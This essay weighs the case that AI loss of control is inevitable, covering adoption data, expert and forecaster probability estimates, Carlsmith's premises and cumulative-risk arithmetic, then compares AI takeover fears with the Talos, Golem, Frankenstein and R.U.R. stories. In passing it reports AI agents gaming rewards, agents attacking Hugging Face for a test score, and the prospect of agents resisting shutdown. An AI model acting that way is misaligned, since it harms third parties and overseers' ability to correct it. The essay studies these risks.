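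They also expect people's work to shift towards telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. Businesses don't want systems they can't control, and regulators and courts can punish those that deploy them anyway. For example, the self-driving car company Cruise lost its permits in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the robotaxi business, while its more cautious competitor Waymo kept expanding.

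Data from 2026 support them on the economy as a whole. In US Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

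AI companies have delegated much faster. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure warrants some caution. Help Net Security reported that people at OpenAI still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. AI companies aren't typical employers, since their staff know the tools well and can quickly test much of the work. But other companies may do the same once the tools suit them.

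Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument is about gradual change. A process that takes forty years gives people more time to react, but it can still end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about supervision is therefore more important than their claim about speed. If people keep real authority over AI systems, it matters much less how many tasks those systems do.

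AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes a similar counterargument, that software far better than its owners at some task hasn't generally disempowered them, even when it makes many decisions along the way. A driver who follows a navigation app still chooses where to go. The comparison holds as long as people choose the goals and delegate only how to reach them. It would fail if a board asked an AI system what the company should aim for and approved whatever it proposed. None of the 2026 figures measures how often this happens, so they can't yet settle the disagreement.

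### Would losing control have to be a catastrophe?

AI Impacts sets out an argument that ends with the claim that the future will be bad by human standards if people don't control it. This doesn't follow from the loss of control alone. A future that nobody steers could still turn out well, and people have rarely steered history very deliberately.

Some optimists think powerful AI systems would cooperate with people or leave them alone, even if the systems had different aims. They point out that species with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out. People swim away from jellyfish, ignore most plankton, and protect bees because bees pollinate crops. These optimists add, much as Bales does, that an AI may do better by dealing peacefully with people than by using force.

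These examples count against the idea that a stronger party always destroys a weaker one. But most species rarely compete for the same things, while AI systems and people would both need land and electricity, so counting peaceful pairs of species is a poor way to predict how AI systems would treat people. Bees are also safe because farmers need them, and AI systems might not need people. People have often destroyed the homes of forest animals that nobody needed, without having anything against the animals.

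A different hope is that people might hand over power willingly and be glad they did. Parents let their grown children take over the family business, and elected governments let central banks set interest rates. If AI systems were wise and cared about people, a similar handover could bring better government than people have ever managed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture made mostly by AI would not obviously be bad in itself, but they would consider losing control of the economy an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards didn't fall. Someone who cares mainly about welfare may disagree, since the future could be worth having even if people didn't steer it.

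But handovers that go well usually have safeguards. A parliament can change the central bank's mandate, and parents who hand over to their children have known them for decades. AI Impacts quotes a comparison by Ajeya Cotra in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He can't tell which of the many applicants are honest and which merely interview well, and if he chooses badly, he may not find out until the money is gone. A handover driven by competition would be worse, because nobody would choose when it happened or on what terms.

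On the most pessimistic view, people without leverage would be safe only by luck. Past governments have committed terrible crimes, but Kulveit and colleagues think their need for people limited how far they could go. A state or economy that ran without people would have no such limit. How it treated people would depend entirely on what its AI systems valued, and people could not correct those values if they were wrong or later changed.

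Calling a good outcome "luck" is too strong if developers can find out what a system values before they depend on it. Young children have almost no leverage over their parents, but most are safe because their parents love them. Teachers, doctors and courts can also step in when parents fail, however, and people who had handed everything to AI systems would have nobody comparable. A peaceful loss of control could therefore turn out well, which makes $p_4$ lower for this route than for a hostile takeover. Drifting into it would still be reckless, because people would have to get the systems' values right before they gave up the power to change them.

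## How probable is it, and does a small risk add up to certainty?

Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophic loss of control from past cases, the way an insurer can for house fires, because it has never happened. The published figures are people's judgements about different outcomes. Some are for human extinction, and others are for an AI takeover that people might survive.

### What AI researchers expect

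Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It released its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face or other later events.

The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In the previous survey, from October 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean hardly moved, while the median doubled. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds.

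The researchers disagreed so much that neither average describes them well. A quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, according to the figures in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

The question is also broader than loss of control. It has no deadline, and it would cover a dictator who used obedient AI to permanently disempower everyone else. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the broad question, even though the narrower outcome can't be more probable, since every case of it also counts under the broad question. Different people answered each version, so no individual's answers were inconsistent, but naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference in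 wording can therefore matter as much as the change between the two surveys.

The sample is another problem. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) adds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. But people who know those ideas well often studied them because they were already worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk asked their audience almost the same question.

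Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put this question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The models agreed with each other far more than the researchers did, but Kauk thinks they were probably repeating their training data, which includes reports of the surveys. Their answers shouldn't count as further evidence.

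### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 that compared experts with "superforecasters", people who have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the design. One question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. These were the median probabilities:

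| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

This question is about deaths, not control, so a peaceful disempowerment wouldn't count, but a war fought with AI weapons might, even if generals controlled the weapons throughout.

It is hard to know which group to trust. The experts know more about AI, but the superforecasters have a better record of prediction, though not for events decades away. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out. Expecting slower progress no longer seems to explain why superforecasters worry less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

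A lower threshold for "catastrophe" produces much higher figures. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 risks and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2030 if people carry on as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions this study shortly after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. The percentages are similar, but the study's threshold is far below extinction, since a bad hurricane can cause roughly $100 billion in losses.

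The same experts put only five risks above 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions. So they thought much of the danger depended on what people did.

### Individual estimates in late 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) records. He didn't say how likely he thought this was, but several others then gave numbers:

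| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | 10 years | Over 10% | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Extinction | 10 years | About 10% | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not given | About 50% | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | 3 years | 70% | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
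| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% | None |
| Paul Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% | None |
| Paul Christiano, November | AI takeover | Not given | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast as they can |

The figures for Hubinger, Irving and Williams come from *Will AI kill us all* (2026), which gives Williams's only as reported in the press. Christiano's September figures come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

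In the transcript of *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. In a takeover, as he defines it, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die, but his definition doesn't require it. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He explained his view at length in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, speaking only for himself.

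Paul Christiano's "coin flip" is for a world in which developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Headlines that give his estimate as 50% leave out this condition. He doesn't expect developers to do that, so he hopes the real probability is much lower, but he thinks the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him afterwards, reported that he also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (quoted in TheZvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). This is an estimate of what AI could do, and a system able to overthrow a government might not try to.

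Nate Soares's claim is also conditional. He told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that everybody would probably die if someone built superintelligence.

Jensen Huang dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). In a sense Hinton agrees. He told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and called 10% only a "not unreasonable" figure (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). Christiano likewise says that any number expresses a subjective opinion. But if 10% has no scientific basis, neither does 0.1%. Yann LeCun is sceptical for a more specific reason, which is that he doubts language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. His doubt is a reason to reject a three-year deadline, but not to dismiss the danger from whatever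 might replace language models.

People who give alarming numbers to journalists aren't a random sample of researchers, since those who think the risk is 1% seldom resign over it. Low numbers can also mislead. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that some optimists probably assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. If so, their forecasts don't support the argument that governments needn't act.

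### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made his reasoning easier to check by dividing it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation, at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
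| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

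In 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The result is sensitive enough for this to be a modest change of mind. If the first two premises were certain, which seems less far-fetched after the progress since 2021, the other four would give

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 9.9\%$$

without any new pessimism about alignment.

Carlsmith's six premises correspond roughly to the four claims in the inevitability argument. The first two concern whether people build the AI ($p_1$), the next two whether its aims conflict with theirs ($p_2$), the fifth whether they lose control ($p_3$), and the sixth how bad that would be ($p_4$). He was least certain of the premises about alignment and about stopping a system that had already begun to seek power.

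### Do long chains understate the risk?

Critics of such calculations say that multiplying many probabilities produces a small answer almost automatically. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%. Most people are reluctant to assign any step a probability as high as 99%, so an author can make nearly any outcome look improbable by adding steps.

A related criticism is that the premises may share a cause. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. Each has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Someone who doesn't know which world this is should give each failure 50%, and might multiply these to get $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$. The correct answer is

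$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^3 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^3 = 36.5\%$$

because the first failure is a strong sign that the world is careless. After seeing it, one should raise the probability of the second failure to 82%, and after seeing both, that of the third to 89%.

Carlsmith's conditional probabilities account for this only if he estimated them well. To judge the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and ask how competent its governments and companies were likely to be. It is easy to picture today's institutions instead and give too low a number. But it is also possible to give too high a number, by overlooking that such damage might frighten governments into acting.

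Carlsmith's estimate also covers only loss of control to power-seeking AI. Institutions could gradually stop needing people even if no AI system sought power. If this second route had a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and were independent of the first, the two together would come to about 10%.

For these reasons, the estimate from a long chain could be too low, perhaps by a lot. Chains are still worth using, because a single overall guess has its own bias. The researchers in 2023 gave the more detailed story a higher probability than the general one, and dividing a story into steps can catch that mistake. Raising a chain's estimate to correct it also doesn't make catastrophe certain. Even in the example with a shared cause, the catastrophe fails to happen nearly two times out of three.

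### Adding up the years

Someone can accept a small estimate and still think catastrophe is inevitable, because people have to survive the risk every year and AI needs to escape only once. If the risk is $r$ in every year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in $t$ years is

$$1 - (1 - r)^t$$

With $r = 1\%$, this is about 10% after ten years and 63% after a century, and it approaches 100% as the years go on.

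Forecasters use this formula for events that keep recurring. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, counted four pandemics in the past century that were large enough for its question, which suggests a risk of 4% a year and 33.5% over ten years. The group's forecasters gave lower ten-year estimates, which ranged from 10% to 30% and combined to 22%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the yearly risk stays the same for ever. This table compares it with two ways in which a risk of 1% could fall:

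| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Halves after 100 years, again after 200 more, then after 400 more, and so on | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| Halves every 20 years | 8% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the danger comes in the first century. After that, the yearly risk is so small that even an endless future adds almost nothing to the total. In the middle row, the risk also falls towards zero, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually.

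They differ in the sum of their yearly risks, which the probability of a catastrophe can never exceed. When the risk halves every 20 years, the yearly risks never add up to more than about 29%, so certainty is impossible. The actual probability is 25%, because people can lose everything only once. In the middle row the sum grows without limit, and whenever that happens the probability tends to 100%. Showing that a catastrophe is certain therefore requires showing that the risk won't fall fast enough to keep the sum limited, not just that some risk will always remain.

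After ten years, the three patterns differ by only about one percentage point each, so a decade without a disaster would be very weak evidence of which pattern we were in.

The argument from repetition also applies to good events. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance that people end the danger for good, for example by finding a reliable way to align any AI system. One or the other will happen eventually. The probability that the catastrophe comes first is

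$$\frac{1}{1 + 3} = 25\%$$

A pessimist can fairly object that "for good" is a hard standard to meet, because a method that works on one generation of AI might fail on the next, and a treaty can collapse.

### What could change the yearly risk

Christiano's September figures, 4% for the first year and 15% over three years, imply that the annual risk is currently rising. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, so reaching 15% takes nearly 6% in each of the second and third years. This makes sense if AI's capabilities are improving faster than people's ability to control it.

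The experts' median forecasts from 2022, which cover a longer period, imply instead that the yearly risk falls, from about 0.24% between 2030 and 2050 to about 0.15% between 2050 and 2100. The experts seem to have thought that the middle of the century would be the most dangerous time, although medians for separate dates don't necessarily reflect any one person's view. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.15%, the cumulative risk would still pass 50% after more than four centuries.

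Several things could lower the yearly risk. Researchers might find alignment methods they can check and reuse. Better computer security would leave an escaped system fewer computers to run on, and trustworthy AI systems could help people monitor the others. Governments could also agree not to build systems above a certain level of capability, which would stop the danger from growing while these other measures caught up.

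Chips and algorithms keep improving, so each year more groups will be able to build a system that only the richest companies can build now. If each dangerous system carries the same small risk and the number of such systems doubles, the yearly risk roughly doubles. Safety work would have to roughly halve the risk from each system to keep the yearly risk from rising.

People can also learn only from failures they survive, such as the July attack, and a year without visible failures might make them careless. Some people seem to be reacting. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a different survey, which found in November 2026 that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop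 frontier AI development.

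## What happens in the stories of Talos, the Golem and Frankenstein?

Of Talos, the Golem and Frankenstein's creature, only Frankenstein's creature sets out to hurt his maker, and he does so after his maker has abandoned him. The older texts mostly don't support the warning that writers on AI often find in them, that whatever people create will turn on them. *Frankenstein or Pygmalion?* (Oancea, 2025), for example, traces today's fear of AI partly to an archetype of creation rebelling against its creator, which it follows back to Lucifer.

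### Talos

Talos was a bronze giant who guarded Crete. Apollonius of Rhodes tells his story in book 4 of the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BC, and Theoi's *Talos* reprints the passage in translation. Zeus has given Talos to his lover Europa, and the giant runs round the island three times a day. When Jason and the Argonauts arrive, thirsty and exhausted, he breaks rocks off the cliff to throw at their ship. His only weak point is one ankle, where thin skin covers a vein. The sorceress Medea calls up spirits of death and bewitches him from the ship's deck. As he lifts more stones, he grazes the ankle on a sharp rock. His ichor, the fluid that gods have instead of blood, runs out like molten lead, and he crashes to the ground.

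Apollodorus lists several other versions in *The Library* (Frazer's translation, 1921). Talos was the last of a bronze race of men, or a gift from the smith god Hephaestus to King Minos, or possibly a bull. A bronze nail closed his vein. Talos died when Medea drove him mad with drugs, or when she promised to make him immortal and then pulled out the nail, or when Poeas shot him in the ankle.

Talos does not disobey or attack the rulers of Crete in any of these versions. He is doing his job when an outsider finds his weak point. In Technica Curiosa's *Talos* (2019), the historian Adrienne Mayor therefore compares Medea to a hacker. Mayor also thinks that Talos surprised his makers, because he agreed to let Medea remove the nail in return for immortality. This part of her reading depends on the version, since in Apollonius nobody offers Talos a bargain and he has no nail.

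Scholars also disagree about whether Talos is a machine. The historian Minsoo Kang considers him a living creature, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete*, while Mayor asks what living creature has a metal body sealed with a bolt. Colavito, in *Adrienne Mayor Claims Talos as a Greek Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, objects that ghosts might drive a sentient being mad but would have no effect on a programmed robot. He may be right about what the ancient Greeks believed, but his point about machines is weaker than it used to be, since people can now talk a language model into breaking its rules without touching its code.

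Talos is dangerous to the Argonauts because he obeys. The poet Simonides told a grimmer story, in which Talos heats himself in a fire and burns Sardinians to death by hugging them. This is closer to the fear that a ruler will use obedient AI against other people than to the fear of losing control. Mayor mentions a later relative, the iron man Talus in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* (1596), who punishes wrongdoers without considering their motives but still stops when his master calls him off.

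### The Golem

The oldest source for the Golem is a few sentences long and doesn't use the word "golem". In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), translated in Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), a rabbi called Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and concludes that a colleague must have made him. He then tells the man to return to his dust. The man has done nothing wrong, and Rubin (2013) points out in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* that the Talmud gives no reason for Zeira's command.

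Medieval mystics wrote instructions for making such a man by reciting combinations of Hebrew letters over earth. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, thought they did this mainly as a spiritual exercise. In his view, as summarised in *Brave New Golems* (Jewish Review of Books), the mystic wanted to contemplate God's creative power, not to get a servant, and dissolved the figure as soon as he had made it. *The Golem in the age of artificial intelligence* (Vudka, 2020) describes an early text in which the artificial man can speak and begs his makers never to repeat the experiment. They erase the first letter of the Hebrew word *emet* ("truth") on his forehead, leaving *met* ("dead"), and he turns to ashes.

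In later tales about the Jews of Poland, the Golem is a servant who becomes dangerous. A German scholar recorded one of these tales in a letter published in 1674, and the folklorist Jacob Grimm printed a similar account in 1808. Grimm's Golem cannot speak, but he understands orders and does the housework. He also grows every day, until he is stronger than everyone else in the house, so people rub out the letter on his forehead while they can still reach it. One owner carelessly waits too long. He orders the Golem to pull off his boots for him, and erases the letter when the Golem bends down. The Golem turns back into a heap of clay, which falls on the man and crushes him.

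This Golem never rebels. He obeys the order that destroys him, and he kills his owner only by collapsing. The owner dies because he put off using a shutdown method that worked only while the Golem was small.

Most scholars date the link between the Golem and Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who died in 1609, to the early nineteenth century. According to *How the Golem Came to Prague*, the tale was first told about various rabbis and towns, then with almost no specific setting, and only later about Prague. In the best-known Prague story, retold in the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Loew brings the Golem to life by putting God's name in his mouth, and puts him to rest before every Sabbath. One Friday Loew forgets, and the Golem suddenly grows and goes on a rampage until Loew runs out of the synagogue and tears the name from the Golem's mouth.

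The familiar story in which the Golem protects the Jews of Prague from their enemies dates from 1909, when Rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published it, though many people think it is ancient. The book's foreword, as given in Posen Library's *The Golem*, promises readers a treasure that had lain in a library for three hundred years. Rubin calls the book a literary forgery. Rosenberg's Golem is sensible but very literal-minded. When Loew's wife has him fetch water and nobody tells him to stop, he floods the house. Loew turns him back into clay once the community no longer needs him.

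Accounts differ on how often the Golem escapes control. Vudka writes that in most stories the Golem becomes independent and wreaks havoc on his creators. Rubin, drawing on Moshe Idel's history of the subject, finds that early modern writers very rarely raised the problem of controlling a Golem, and that Rosenberg only hinted at it. Both could be right if Vudka mostly has modern versions in mind. Paul Wegener's 1920 film and H. Leivick's 1921 play gave the Golem's escape much more prominence, in what Rubin calls the style of *Frankenstein*.

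Rubin adds that modern readers often find the Golem reassuring, because somebody always stops him in the end. They take the story to mean that technology can be threatening without inevitably escaping control. Grimm's version is less reassuring, because the man who stops the Golem doesn't survive.

### Frankenstein

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student called Victor Frankenstein spends nearly two years building a man, partly from human remains. When the creature opens his eyes, Victor is so horrified that he runs out of the room. The creature wanders off, and Victor is relieved and tells nobody.

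The creature later tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." By his account, he learned to speak by watching a family through a crack in their cottage wall, and secretly gathered firewood for them. The blind old father talked to him kindly, but the son came home, saw him and beat him. He saved a girl from drowning, and her companion shot him. After all this he killed for the first time, strangling Victor's little brother, and planted evidence that got an innocent servant hanged.

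The creature asks Victor to build him a mate and promises that the two of them will leave for the wilds of South America. Victor agrees, but changes his mind when the work is well advanced. He fears that the mate might refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. He also fears that the couple might have children, and that "a race of devils" would threaten the survival of humanity. He tears the unfinished body apart. The creature takes revenge by killing Victor's best friend and then his bride. Victor pursues him to the Arctic and dies there on an explorer's ship. The creature grieves over the body and leaves, saying that he will burn himself to death.

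In Oancea's reading, the creature seems monstrous largely because a man made him in defiance of nature, and people expect such pride to be punished. This is the closest any reading of the three older stories comes to making catastrophe a necessary result of creation. Victor encourages this reading by warning others against dangerous knowledge. But the creature blames the way people treated him. His word alone would be poor evidence, because he is trying to persuade Victor to build the mate, but the order of events supports him. Shelley never shows what would have become of a creature whose maker had stayed, so the novel can't settle whether creating him made catastrophe inevitable.

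Shelley's characters can stop dangerous projects, even if they do so late. Victor's refusal to finish the mate is a rare case in these stories of somebody choosing not to build. He knows how to make her, and the creature is threatening him, but he stops for the sake of people he will never meet. The creature tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master," and Victor still refuses. He suffers greatly for this because the first creature is already free. The explorer also gives up his dangerous voyage when his crew demands it, although Victor urges them to go on.

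### From one creature to a rival species

Victor only imagines a new race, but Samuel Butler described one in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, and that people were creating their own successors by constantly improving machines. He predicted that people would spend more and more of their lives looking after machines until they couldn't manage without them, but he didn't predict a revolt. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, much as people treat horses, because they would need people to maintain them. His scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment than to an AI takeover.

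Butler wrote that no thoughtful person could doubt that machines would eventually rule the world. He called on people to destroy every machine immediately, and said that if they couldn't, this would prove they were already slaves. He was a satirist, and it is hard to say how much of this he meant. But even he treated machine rule as inevitable only if people kept the machines. In his novel *Erewhon*, the inhabitants destroy their more recent machines.

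The Czech writer Karel Čapek added a collective, violent revolt in *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in 1921. The play introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour, according to an essay in The Conversation. Čapek's robots are made of artificial flesh, and a factory on an island sells them as cheap workers. The robots take over nearly all the work, governments use them as soldiers, and women stop having children. The robots then rise up and kill every human except one, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

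Even this revolt has particular causes. Governments gave the robots weapons, and one of the factory's scientists altered a few hundred of them to make them more like people. The managers noticed signs of trouble but kept production going. One of them says that demand ran the factory, since the whole world wanted robots. This is an early form of the argument from competition. Another manager had planned to build different robots for each nation, so that they would hate each other and never unite. He had the same hope as people who now want several rival AI developers to keep each other's systems in check.

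### Wiener's literal-minded magic

The mathematician Norbert Wiener connected some of these stories with computers in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). He called the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague" (quoted in Vudka), but Rubin notes that the Golem hardly appears in the book beyond its title. Wiener took his main warning from tales about magic.

In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200. They soon learn that a factory machine has killed their son, and his employer offers them £200 in compensation. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a young man enchants a broom to carry water but doesn't know the words to stop it. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

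Wiener thought that learning machines could be dangerous in the same way. A machine programmed to win a war might sacrifice its own side unless the programmers had included survival in their definition of victory. He also rejected the reply that people could switch the machine off, because they would have to know in time that something had gone wrong.

This explains some modern failures better than a story of revolt does. The agent that put a bucket over its head did what its reward literally specified, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for a test score. But unlike a broom, some of those agents seem to have known that they were doing wrong, so a more carefully worded request may not have been enough to stop them.

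### Where the comparisons break down

Authors decide how their stories end, so none of these plots is evidence about what real machines will do. They can still help to separate different kinds of failure:

| Story | What goes wrong | Does the creation turn on people? | Closest modern worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talos | An enemy exploits a weak point | No, he attacks only outsiders, as his job requires | Hacking and manipulation |
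| Grimm's Golem | The owner waits too long to stop him | No | A system that outgrows its safeguards |
| The Golem of Prague | The rabbi forgets a precaution | Yes, in a rage | Operator error |
| *Frankenstein* | The maker abandons his creation | Yes, for revenge | Careless development |
| "Darwin among the Machines" | People become dependent | No | Gradual disempowerment |
| *R.U.R.* | People arm and alter a servant class | Yes, all together | AI takeover |

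Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, also compares Talos and the Golem with modern AI. He finds that artificial agents in history consistently have limited autonomy and explicit ways for people to override them, and concludes that the ethical danger comes more from people giving up responsibility than from the machines' autonomy. His choice of cases affects this result, because he leaves out *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, in which the makers have no override, as products of a later literary tradition. Talos is also a doubtful example of an agent that people can override, since Minos cannot control him through his nail, which in Apollodorus lets an enemy kill him.

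As Talos's nail illustrates, anything that lets an owner shut a system down may also let an attacker do so. Medea defeats a single giant, but AI systems run as many copies, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them. Developers can also repair a weakness in every copy once they know about it.

Grimm's Golem bends down and lets his forehead be reached because he has no goal that being erased would prevent him from achieving. Unlike him, an AI agent with long-term goals might have a reason to resist being shut down. The Golem's growth is also obvious to everyone in the house, while a company may not notice that its AI systems have gained new abilities.

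Scholem noticed another difference in 1965, at the dedication of an Israeli computer he had named Golem Aleph. He doubted that the Golem of Prague could correct its own mistakes, but thought the new one seemed able to learn and improve itself. This ability makes an AI system easier to correct than a clay servant, but it also means the system can learn things nobody intended to teach it.

Frankenstein's creature has human needs, so a friend or a kinder maker could plausibly have saved him. Nobody knows whether an AI system has needs or would respond to kindness. Victor's failure to plan for what his creature might do once alive is a closer parallel to AI development. A company makes a similar mistake if it releases an agent before working out how to monitor it, whether or not the agent feels anything.

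*R.U.R.* looks most like the modern fear of AI takeover, but its robots revolt partly out of contempt for their masters. The essay in The Conversation describes a common assumption that a mind built to serve will want to be free. The main arguments for AI takeover don't depend on this assumption, because a system could harm people while pursuing some other goal, without resenting anyone.

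## Do these stories shape what people expect of AI?

Isaac Asimov, who wrote some of the best-known robot stories, coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear of mechanical men. In his fiction, people distrust all robots, especially those that look human, even though manufacturers build every robot to obey laws against harming people. The manufacturers try hard to reassure the public, sometimes by hiding the truth.

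Stories like *Frankenstein* may make people fear thinking machines, as Asimov's name for the fear suggests, but the influence could also run the other way. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines rebel, and writers may give their audience the fears it already has. So finding that frightened people know the stories doesn't show that the stories frightened them. Better evidence would come from an experiment that showed a story to a randomly chosen group and found that they expected different things of AI than people who hadn't been shown it. Most of the existing evidence is much weaker than that.

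### What the British public had heard

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) examines 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and hope to be free of work but fear becoming redundant. They hope AI will fulfil their desires but fear that people will stop needing each other. They also hope AI will give them power over others but fear that it will turn against them.

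Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), then put these ideas to the public in an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the United Kingdom. These are the results for the eight hopes and fears:

| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
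| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

The 30% for "uprising" is based on the statement "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Someone could agree with that and still expect the computers to stay obedient, so the figure is not the share of people who expected a revolt. Between 20% and 23% of each age group thought what the statement described would affect them in their lifetime.

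People sometimes thought a less familiar story was more likely. More people had heard of uprising than of dominance, which the survey described as smarter weapons for the military, but more thought dominance was likely.

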